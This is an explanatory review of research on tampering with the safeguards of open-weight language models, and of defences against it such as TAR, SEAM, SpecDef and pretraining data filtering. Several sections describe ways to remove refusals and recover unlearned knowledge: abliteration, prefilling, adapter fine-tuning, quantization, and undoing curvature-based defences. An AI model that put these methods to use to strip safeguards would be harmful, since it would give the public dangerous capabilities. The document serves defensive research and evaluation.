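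Adapters raise a different problem because an adapter is a separate file. Using one leaves the original weights unchanged, so their checksum, a short code computed from a file to reveal alterations, still matches the one the developer published. But when the model runs, the software adds the adapter's contribution to those weights. If the user permanently merges the adapter into the weights, the model behaves as it did with the separate adapter, apart from small rounding differences, but the checksum no longer matches.

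An adapter that weakens safeguards should count as tampering whether or not it is merged into the model's weights, because it changes the parameters in effect during the run either way. Researchers generally take this view. Hossain and colleagues list adapters among attacks on weights, and Sanyal, Ray and Mandal trained a defence called AntiDote against a second network that learned to generate malicious adapters. If the adapter is unmerged, however, deleting its file restores the original safeguards.

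Activation steering is the hardest technique to classify as a change to code, data or parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The model computes new activations for every input and discards them afterwards. Someone who controls the computer can alter them as they pass between layers, changing the model's behaviour without training it. In one common version, abliteration, the user removes the patterns in the activations that are associated with refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* describes it as a lightweight technique that can modify an open model while it runs.

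Steering changes a model's activations and can leave the stored weights and code of the original release unchanged. Treating activations as a fourth target, alongside code, data and parameters, is simpler than fitting steering into one of those three, and it makes clear that a user can get past refusal training without fine-tuning anything. Steering could be classed as a change to code, because the user needs software to make the alteration, but this would group it with switching off the output filter, which defeats a different safeguard. It could also be classed as a change to parameters, because people can often build the same alteration permanently into the weights.

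Quantization, the usual way to compress a model for ordinary computers, changes the weights even when the user has no ill intent. At four bits per weight, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 possible values. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others showing that this can weaken unlearning.

Suppose, for example, that the 16 permitted values run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, and that unlearning moved one weight from 0.231 to 0.238. Both round to 0.25, so quantization erases the difference. If this happens to enough of the weights, some of the suppressed knowledge may return. Real methods choose their permitted values more carefully, but coarse rounding can still erase small changes. Quantization can't restore the content of the missing documents in the example, because the model never had weights that encoded it.

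Someone who compresses the model in this way weakens a safeguard unintentionally and may never find out. A definition of tampering that required bad intent would exclude this case, even though the resulting model is just as unsafe as if the safeguard had been weakened deliberately.

### Competing definitions of tampering

Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as tampering, so "tamper resistance" can mean different things in different papers. The narrowest definition in common use counts only attacks that directly modify the weights. It comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the defence TAR.

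In their notation, θ_G stands for the weights of a model released with a safeguard G, and an attack changes these weights to θ_G′. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if safety_metric(θ_G′), a measure of the attacked model's safety, stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. For a safeguard that restricts knowledge, the metric is the model's error rate on questions about a hazardous field. For refusal training, it is the share of harmful requests for which attempts to bypass the refusals fail. The released model must also score well on ordinary abilities, because otherwise a developer could achieve perfect safety by overwriting the weights with noise.

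Tamirisa and colleagues' definition of tamper resistance assumes that the attacker has limited computing power, such as enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Limiting the attacker's computing power makes resistance measurable and avoids requiring safeguards to withstand unlimited training, which none could.

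It covers only two of the five changes in the table, the two kinds of fine-tuning. Steering does not count because it can leave the weights unchanged, and Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks through the prompt. Quantization changes the weights, but they tested only deliberate fine-tuning. A safeguard could therefore pass all their tests and still fail when someone steers or quantizes the model.

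Che and colleagues define tampering more broadly, as changes to weights or activations. They tested six kinds, two of which act on activations or on the numbers that represent the input text. The other four act on weights and include pruning, which deletes weights that seem to contribute little, and fine-tuning an adapter on harmless encyclopedia text. Hossain and colleagues adopt the same definition and distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose.

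Unlike Tamirisa and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues also require that the model keep most of its general abilities for tampering to count as successful. In their main comparison, this means losing no more than 10% of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, a badly damaged model that agrees to everything and answers in gibberish could look like a serious failure of the safeguard. They acknowledge that not every real attacker would need the condition. Someone who wants a single piece of dangerous information may not care whether the model keeps its other abilities.

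This broader definition still excludes the first and fourth rows of the table. Leaving out the filter is reasonable, because someone who holds the weights can always switch off a program on their own computer, so there is nothing to test. The reasons for leaving out prompts are weaker. Customers of closed models can write prompts too, so the problem is not specific to open weights, and researchers already test for it separately. Che and colleagues ran five prompt-based attacks alongside their six tampering attacks but kept the two groups separate.

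Che and colleagues also argue that tampering tests can partly stand in for prompt tests. They propose testing models under harsher attacks than users are likely to attempt, just as engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. In their experiments with 65 models that had undergone unlearning, fine-tuning generally recovered more of the suppressed knowledge than the best prompt-based attacks did, and the success of the two kinds of attack was correlated. If that held for all models, one that withstood fine-tuning would probably withstand weaker attacks as well. But a model trained specifically to resist fine-tuning might break this pattern and remain vulnerable to prompt-based attacks.

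### Tampering without any training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this possibility. It argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves have options that need fewer resources and leave the weights unchanged. The study covers three models with very different safeguards.

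The largest of the three models is Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The second, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, had safety measures built into its pretraining. According to the project's page, *Safety Pretraining*, its makers used a classifier to score the safety of web text, rewrote harmful text with added context, and turned other web text into examples of refusal. The third is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a self-destructive safeguard added. *Self-Destructive Language Models* describes a safeguard of this type, with which a model keeps its abilities in legitimate use but loses much of its performance when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

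The study tried two families of attack on each model. The first works through text, combining a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) with prefilling, in which the user writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues it. Because a language model extends the text it is given, one that would normally refuse may continue an answer that has already begun. The second family suppresses refusal in the model's activations.

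Both attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful responses on safety benchmarks, including in models whose safeguards were meant to improve robustness to fine-tuning. The self-destructive model was vulnerable because its defence depends on what happens during harmful fine-tuning, which neither attack involves.

A second ICML study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, applied abliteration and prefilling to models with defences designed to survive fine-tuning, and measured the results on three sets of harmful requests. Fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded before the attacks. Afterwards, between 16% and 97% succeeded, depending on the case, so these attacks do not defeat every defence equally.

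These percentages measure how often the models gave harmful responses, not how much those responses would help a criminal. The three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* are also small, with one to nine billion weights, and may not know how to make a pathogen more transmissible even if they agree to explain it. There is therefore strong evidence that refusals can fail without any training, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models are.

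The SafeLM result also does not show that leaving documents out of the training data is useless. SafeLM was trained on rewritten versions of harmful material and on added refusals, which shape how a model responds to a harmful request, whereas the company in the example withheld the knowledge. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction and report that filtering out a whole scientific domain appears to give more durable protection than filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses. Suppressing refusals does not give a model facts it never learned, but a prompt can supply them.

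*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before they release a model. This is a sensible addition to the definitions above, and the extra tests should take little computing power because the attacks need no training. A developer who reports only that a model withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning has not tested the easier attacks, which a hobbyist would probably try first.

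Developers can also train against such attacks. The preprint *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes Abliteration-Resistant Tuning. It covers the same two attacks as the second ICML study and probably reports the same experiments. The method includes abliteration in the safety training, so that the model learns to refuse even when someone interferes with its activations, and developers can combine it with existing defences. According to the preprint, the method reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning. However, the harmful knowledge from pretraining remains in the weights, and an attacker may still reach it in a way that the developer did not train against.

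## Training a safeguard to survive fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training shapes a model's behaviour at release but does not account for later fine-tuning. Since 2022, researchers have tried to account for an attacker's fine-tuning when they train the model, so that the released weights are a bad starting point for harmful fine-tuning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published with their definition of tamper resistance, is a standard baseline for such defences.

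### What a defence has to achieve

Under that definition, the safety of the attacked weights, safety_metric(θ_G′), must stay high across a broad set of strong attacks with limited computing power, and the released model must stay capable. Weights overwritten with random numbers would meet only the first condition. Such a model would score about 25% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, the same as guessing, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would not raise that score. But it would do no better on history or law.

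Tamirisa and colleagues took their main safety score from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous facts instead of asking for those facts directly, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous facts. The capability score came from MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, excluding those related to the restricted field.

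*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines the same goal in terms of the attacker's training budget. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and φ the maximum harmfulness the developer will accept. Resistance is strong if f(t) ≤ φ for every t, and weak if this holds only up to some number of steps, which the developer tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. At present, researchers have to settle for weak resistance. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

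*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* adds three conditions. Stability means the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as before, which matches Tamirisa and colleagues' demand for capability. Generalization means the defence works against harmful examples the developer did not have. Trainability means people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. This last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But without it, people with harmless projects would have a reason to break the defence, and attackers could use their methods.

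### How TAR works

TAR simulates attacks during the developer's own training, measures how well each one worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well. This is a form of meta-learning, which optimises how a model will perform after further training. Meta-learning is usually used to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly, but TAR uses it to make learning hazardous tasks as slow as possible.

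The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be tamper-resistant. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method called Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point towards those vectors. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves the model's other abilities.

The second stage consists of 750 rounds for the knowledge safeguards. Each round has five steps:

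1. The software fine-tunes the current weights θ for 64 steps as an attacker might, for example on hazardous biology text, or on harmless text followed by hazardous text.
2. At intervals during this simulated attack, it measures the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on hazardous text that the attack did not use. A low value means that the attack is failing.
3. It computes the gradient of L_TR at each of these points and averages the results over the simulated attacks.
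4. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and computes the gradient of a second loss, L_retain, on harmless text.
5. It discards the attacked weights and updates the original ones with both gradients.

Over many rounds, this approximately solves

min over θ of: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks drawn from the training set A_train. D_TR is the hazardous text used to measure the attack's success, and D_retain is the harmless text. The two λs set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_retain to 1 and λ_TR to 4 in biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 in chemical security.

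The retain loss is itself a sum of two terms:

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θG0(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction error on a harmless text x. In the other term, h_θ(x) is the model's activations on x, and h_θG0(x) is its activations on x as it stood after the first stage. The squared distance between them grows if the model starts to process harmless text differently. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this term helped preserve general ability.

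The fifth step uses an approximate gradient. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each original weight influenced all 64 updates of the simulated attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead assumes that the attack adds a fixed amount to each weight. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, the attack moves it to 0.47, and the gradient there shows that a higher value would hinder the attacker. TAR then raises the original 0.50 slightly, assuming the next attack will again subtract about 0.03. This assumption is crude, but researchers had already used it successfully in other meta-learning.

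Tamirisa and colleagues also saved computation by treating each 64-step run as a series of shorter attacks, so that one run provided many measurements. They still needed eight 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics cards to train a model with eight billion weights, and they list the computing demands of larger models as a limitation. The longer they made the simulated attacks, between 8 and 64 steps, the longer the defended model held out against a 1,000-step attack.

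### Why maximizing entropy worked better

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Someone who fine-tunes a model on hazardous text tries to lower its cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The obvious defence, used in earlier work, is to train the model so that this loss is as high as possible after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran into two problems when they trained a model to maximize cross-entropy loss during a simulated attack. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, so maximizing it can make training diverge. The model also learned to produce a very large loss in the first few steps of the simulated attack while the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker could have overcome the safeguard by fine-tuning for longer.

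TAR maximizes entropy instead. If the model gives probability p_i to token i, its entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, summed over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Meta's Llama 3 models, used in these experiments, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so their maximum entropy is about 11.76. Training with this target eventually kept the model's entropy close to the maximum at every step of the simulated attack, whereas the cross-entropy target had affected only the beginning. Tamirisa and colleagues found this by experiment and do not offer a proof.

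In one biosecurity attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The same attack restored the knowledge of a model protected by LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps.

The 1,000-step result is weaker than it first appeared. Outside researchers noticed that TAR's resistance at that length depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug in a software library that had limited their original tests to orders also used in TAR's training. After fixing the bug, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied beyond that. They also had to retrain their models after finding hazardous text in the supposedly harmless dataset.

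Entropy is not a suitable target for refusals, because a model that produces random tokens is not refusing. The loss L_TR for refusals instead comes from direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of answers. This loss is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge safeguards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two fields. Most ran for 500 steps, much longer than the simulated attacks, and they varied in data, optimizer and step size. The table compares how the undefended model, TAR and RMU, an unlearning method, performed after the attacks. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

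| Field | Hazardous questions, undefended | Same, RMU after attacks | Same, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In biosecurity, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above chance. After the attacks, the RMU model had regained an average of 39.9 of these points and the TAR model only 10.2, a large improvement on earlier methods.

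The biosecurity version also lost 12.6 points of general knowledge, or about 30% of what the original model had scored above chance. Developers can choose a milder setting, with λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, which kept most of the protection with less than half the loss. General knowledge was then 62.5%, and the average after attacks was 39.9%. Even so, a company whose model competes on benchmarks would be reluctant to give up five points.

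TAR also worked unevenly across attacks, which the average does not show. Eighteen of the 26 biosecurity attacks left the model's score at 30% or lower, but two that trained adapters raised it to 68% and 62%, close to the undefended score. Some attacks with unfamiliar step sizes reached about 60%. Someone who holds the weights can try several attacks and keep the best result. The most effective attack was also among those that need the least compute, because adapters take little compute to train. TAR's training for biosecurity had simulated only attacks that update every weight, which probably explains why the adapter attacks did so well. TAR held up better in chemical security and cybersecurity, where no attack brought the score above 38%, although the undefended model knew less about those subjects to begin with.

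Tamirisa and colleagues think that developers could fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to training. An early version of TAR was weak against attacks that alternated between training on hazardous and harmless text, which brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7%. When they added a similar attack to the simulated ones, the score fell to 29.7%. This is encouraging for developers who know which attacks to expect, but if they learn of an attack after release, they can add it only to the next model's training.

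TAR did allow harmless fine-tuning. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous questions rose by only two points. But users have to keep hazardous material out of their data, because when TAR resists an attack, the model's general knowledge also collapses. A university biology department could cause this collapse accidentally by including hazardous material in its training data.

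The results for refusals were much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then measured how often attempts to get past their refusals succeeded. After this fine-tuning, 72.5% of attempts succeeded on the original Llama model and 63.9% on the TAR version. Before any tampering, the TAR version was the less safe of the two, with 31.4% of attempts succeeding compared with 14.7% for the original, and its conversation score had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer would be releasing a worse model in exchange for slightly better safety after an attack. The refusal version had only 100 rounds of training, so more might have helped, but a harder problem is that the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests.

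Tamirisa and colleagues' own attacks are a useful first test of their defence, but developers tend to overrate the defences they build. Hossain and colleagues repeat a finding that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, whereas outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

### Self-destructing models

The idea behind TAR goes back to a 2022 paper by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues. *Self-Destructing Models* proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes more data, or more training steps and therefore more computing power, than starting from scratch.

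Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then changes the model's starting weights to keep the attacker's loss high. Its developers tested it on a small BERT-style model, an older type used mostly to classify text. They wanted to stop anyone from fine-tuning the model to identify a person's gender from a text, while still allowing it to learn to identify the person's profession. MLAC largely achieved this. Simpler training against the harmful task, without simulated fine-tuning, did not make the attack significantly harder.

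MLAC did not work well on a larger model that generates text. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to Llama-3-8B, training diverged until they capped the loss. In biosecurity, the resulting model scored 49.1% on general knowledge and 50.6% on hazardous questions after attacks, worse than TAR on both. TAR is their own method, so researchers more invested in MLAC might have got better results from it.

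An MLAC model learns the harmful task slowly, but nothing in it is destroyed. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trains the model so that an attacker's progress on the harmful task damages the model elsewhere. It does this by making the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, g_a, point in the opposite direction to the gradient on ordinary examples, g_b. Their alignment is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

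A short calculation shows why this hurts the attacker. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ − η·g_a. The loss on ordinary tasks, L_b, then becomes approximately

L_b(θ − η·g_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η·(g_a · g_b)

If the gradients point in opposing directions, g_a · g_b is negative and the loss on ordinary tasks goes up. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine similarity is −0.5, and η is 0.01, each step adds 0.005 to the loss. At that rate, 500 steps would add 2.5, enough to ruin a language model. The real figure will differ because both gradients change as the weights move, and SEAM's training sets their directions only at the released weights.

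The full objective has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful examples, so that the attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in taking them. The other trains the model to refuse, which also keeps the first term from ruining the model before release. Training the gradients' directions would normally require second derivatives for every pair of weights, and a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ such pairs. SEAM instead estimates the result by comparing gradients at slightly different weights. The training took only 500 steps, with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples.

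According to *Self-Destructive Language Models*, which tested SEAM on models with three to eight billion weights, weak attacks leave the models mostly harmless, while strong ones make them collapse. If this holds up, an attacker gets either a model that refuses or one that is useless. But the attacker can still start again from the original file, or suppress the refusals without fine-tuning.

Several related methods damage the model in different ways. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce a fixed string of tokens after that step. SDD makes good answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning. Token Buncher (2026) applies the idea to harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards harmful answers instead of supplying examples of them.

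### Noised and rerouted representations

Another group of defences changes how a model represents harmful text internally. When a model processes a request about toxins, its activations encode what the request is about, and later layers use this information to compose an answer. Without this information, the later layers cannot answer the request.

RepNoise, a 2024 method meant to withstand fine-tuning, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, mainly defend against harmful prompts. They push the model's activations on harmful text to a right angle with those of the original model, so that the two have as little in common as possible.

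Neither circuit breakers nor RepNoise survived fine-tuning in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. With circuit breakers, only 1.4% of attempts to get past the model's refusals succeeded before fine-tuning, but 84.8% succeeded afterwards, more than for the ordinary Llama model. With RepNoise, the rate rose from 18.8% to 74.5%. The two results are not strictly comparable because RepNoise protected an older model, Llama-2-7B.

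Random Mapping, TAR's first stage, belongs to the same family, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested it alone. It lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, almost to chance, but attacks then raised the score to 61.6% on average. With the simulated attacks added, the average score after attacks was 35.2%. Scrambling the activations apparently hides most of the knowledge but leaves enough in place for a short round of training to recover it.

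### Training against perturbation

Vaccine and Booster, both from 2024, treat fine-tuning as a disturbance that the model should learn to tolerate. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on requests it used to refuse. Vaccine looks for the small shift that would do most harm to the model's refusals and trains the model to refuse despite it. In symbols, it solves

min over θ of: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, ε)

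where ε is the shift, ρ is the largest size allowed, and L is the loss on pairs of harmful requests and refusals. A later version, Targeted Vaccine, does this only in certain layers. Booster looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

These methods need no long simulated attacks, so they take less compute than TAR. But they prepare the model for small changes, and a determined attacker can make large ones. *Self-Destructive Language Models* observes that much of this earlier work assumed an attacker who fine-tunes a closed model through the company's interface. There, the company can limit the step size and the amount of data, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights chooses both.

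### Theoretical limits on slowing fine-tuning down

Experiments can show that a defence failed against particular attacks, but not whether a better version would succeed. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this question mathematically in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They treat training-based defences as attempts to control the convergence rate, which is how quickly fine-tuning reaches a low loss.

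The convergence rate depends on the curvature of the loss, or how sharply its slope changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(M·a² + b²), where M is large. The loss is steep in a and shallow in b. If the step size η exceeds 2/M, each update overshoots in a and the loss grows without bound. With the safe choice η = 1/M, each step reduces b by only a fraction 1/M of its current value. Reducing b to 1% of its starting value takes 458 steps if M is 100 and about 46,000 if M is 10,000.

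The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, which is M in this example. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) presents a theory of defence in which the developer makes the condition number large for the harmful task and keeps it small for harmless ones. The analysis concerns linear models, which are far simpler than language models.

Rosati and colleagues chose to slow an attacker through curvature after rejecting two alternatives. The first was to start the model far from any weights that would serve the attacker, but a capable pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The second was to start it at a point where every small change to the weights makes it worse at the attacker's task. Such points are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and standard techniques can escape them.

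SpecDef was designed to show that curvature can protect against fine-tuning. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef replaces this with two weights, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. The output stays the same, but increasing the second weight by just 0.0001 now doubles it. Ordinary fine-tuning steps therefore destabilize the model, while steps small enough to avoid this make almost no progress. In a real network, SpecDef selects some weight matrices, increases how much they stretch their input in the directions they already stretch most, and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect.

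When Rosati and colleagues enlarged these directions 10,000-fold in Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to restore biosecurity knowledge broke the model within about 10 to 20 steps, at all five step sizes they tried. Even far larger factors changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than a point. Unlike TAR, SpecDef needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds. However, it fails the trainability condition completely because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

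Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo any method that slows fine-tuning through the weights' curvature. Doing so makes the model larger, with an overhead that grows in proportion to the model's size. They also proved, under common assumptions about the network and its data, that a developer cannot get unlimited control over curvature from any part of the network except the weight matrices, so the defence cannot be moved elsewhere.

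The resources an attacker needs grow much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about four times larger again, and undoing a factor of 10 million required one about ten times larger. Making the defence a hundred times stronger therefore multiplied the weights needed for the attack by only two and a half. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on a gaming computer.

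For a trillion-weight model, a tenfold increase would put the attack out of reach of hobbyists and many companies if the result holds at that scale, which nobody has tested. Rosati and colleagues expect such defences to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons. The defence would therefore protect the public only until somebody with enough hardware shared a copy with the safeguard removed.

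It is less clear how far the theorem applies to TAR and SEAM, because neither is designed to raise curvature. Rosati and colleagues argue that it applies to any method designed to maximize the time harmful fine-tuning takes. They also report that ordinary fine-tuning defeated all the earlier defences they tested once they varied the step size. The theorem does not cover safeguards that work by other means, such as never training the model on hazardous material.

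*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) argues that curvature is only part of what slows an attacker. Its lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss also depends on the size of the gradients during fine-tuning. One step lowers the loss by roughly η‖∇L‖², where η is the learning rate, so gradients a tenth as large lower it by a hundredth as much. A developer should therefore put the model on a plateau, where the loss on harmful data is high but nearly flat. TAR's entropy target had a similar effect in practice: the attacker's loss stayed high and almost stopped falling.

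Rosati and colleagues doubt that flat loss landscapes protect a model, because an attacker can take larger steps where gradients are small. Their view is compatible with the newer paper's if the flat region also has a few very steep directions, which would make larger steps risky for the attacker. The newer paper does recommend combining small gradients with high condition numbers. But Rosati and colleagues showed how to remove the steep directions, so the combination may well have the same weakness as SpecDef.

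Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety setting, where nobody is trying to break the safeguard, and a security setting, where somebody is. Their theorem rules out guarantees only in the security setting. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails is not trying to remove its refusals and will not enlarge the model to get around a defence, so slowing harmful changes could still prevent accidents. This would require a version of SpecDef that blocks harmful changes but permits harmless ones, which they leave to future work. For security, they suggest looking at encryption and hardware that checks what it is running, both of which would restrict what people can do with the weights.

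## Keeping or taking dangerous knowledge out of the model

Most of the defences above try to make dangerous knowledge already in the model harder to use. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training by unlearning. Missing knowledge should resist tampering better than a trained refusal.

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so training it on a few examples of compliance can be enough to undo the refusals. If the model never learned the hazardous biology, the attacker needs material on every topic they want it to help with. This takes more training and, more importantly, someone who can find the right documents.

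### An experiment with filtered training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter has two stages. A program searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which one of Meta's Llama models compiled from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it scores as hazardous. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model.

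In practice, they often skipped the classifier. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific and instructional text, they compared two filters. The strong filter again removed every document the blocklist flagged (9.36%), while the weak one removed only those the classifier rejected (4.96%). Both discarded many harmless documents.

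*Deep Ignorance* measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, it also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

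O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, which lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the post-training defences tested, all based on circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. One attack on the filtered models' activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the answers were scored separately, so it may have taught the models to guess better.

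Ten thousand steps is still not much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on a single data-centre graphics card, or about $50. The data is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. A real attacker might need experts to assemble the material, although nobody has established how good it would have to be, and only one attacker has to pay for this.

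AISI considers training data curation and audits with full access to the model the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. AISI researchers worked on the study, so this is not an independent endorsement. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper called the result a proof of concept and stressed that precise filtering is hard at scale. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly.

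### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well the filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, which is a good reason to combine the two defences. But no combination of defences withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

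O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the right passage gets little extra help from the model. This is convincing when a single abstract contains the answer, but less so for a much more capable model, which might combine dozens of papers into a plan that the person could not have made alone.

They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit cues in the questions.

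### Where filtering helped little

Filtering has not worked everywhere. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss. In other studies they cite, it gave no durable protection against simple tendencies, such as producing toxic text, or on niche scientific topics. They suspect that implementation details matter a lot, but this is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to remove it.

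Some researchers have found that training on less toxic text can make a model easier to provoke into toxic output, and have suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies such as toxicity but not to precise knowledge, because a model can be rude using words it learned from polite documents, while the details of a laboratory method appear in only a few places. They tested filtered models from the Safety Pretraining project, which had targeted harmful content in general, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

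Niche topics are harder to explain, because they also consist of precise knowledge. Perhaps a model that knows the surrounding field needs only a little new material to fill a small gap.

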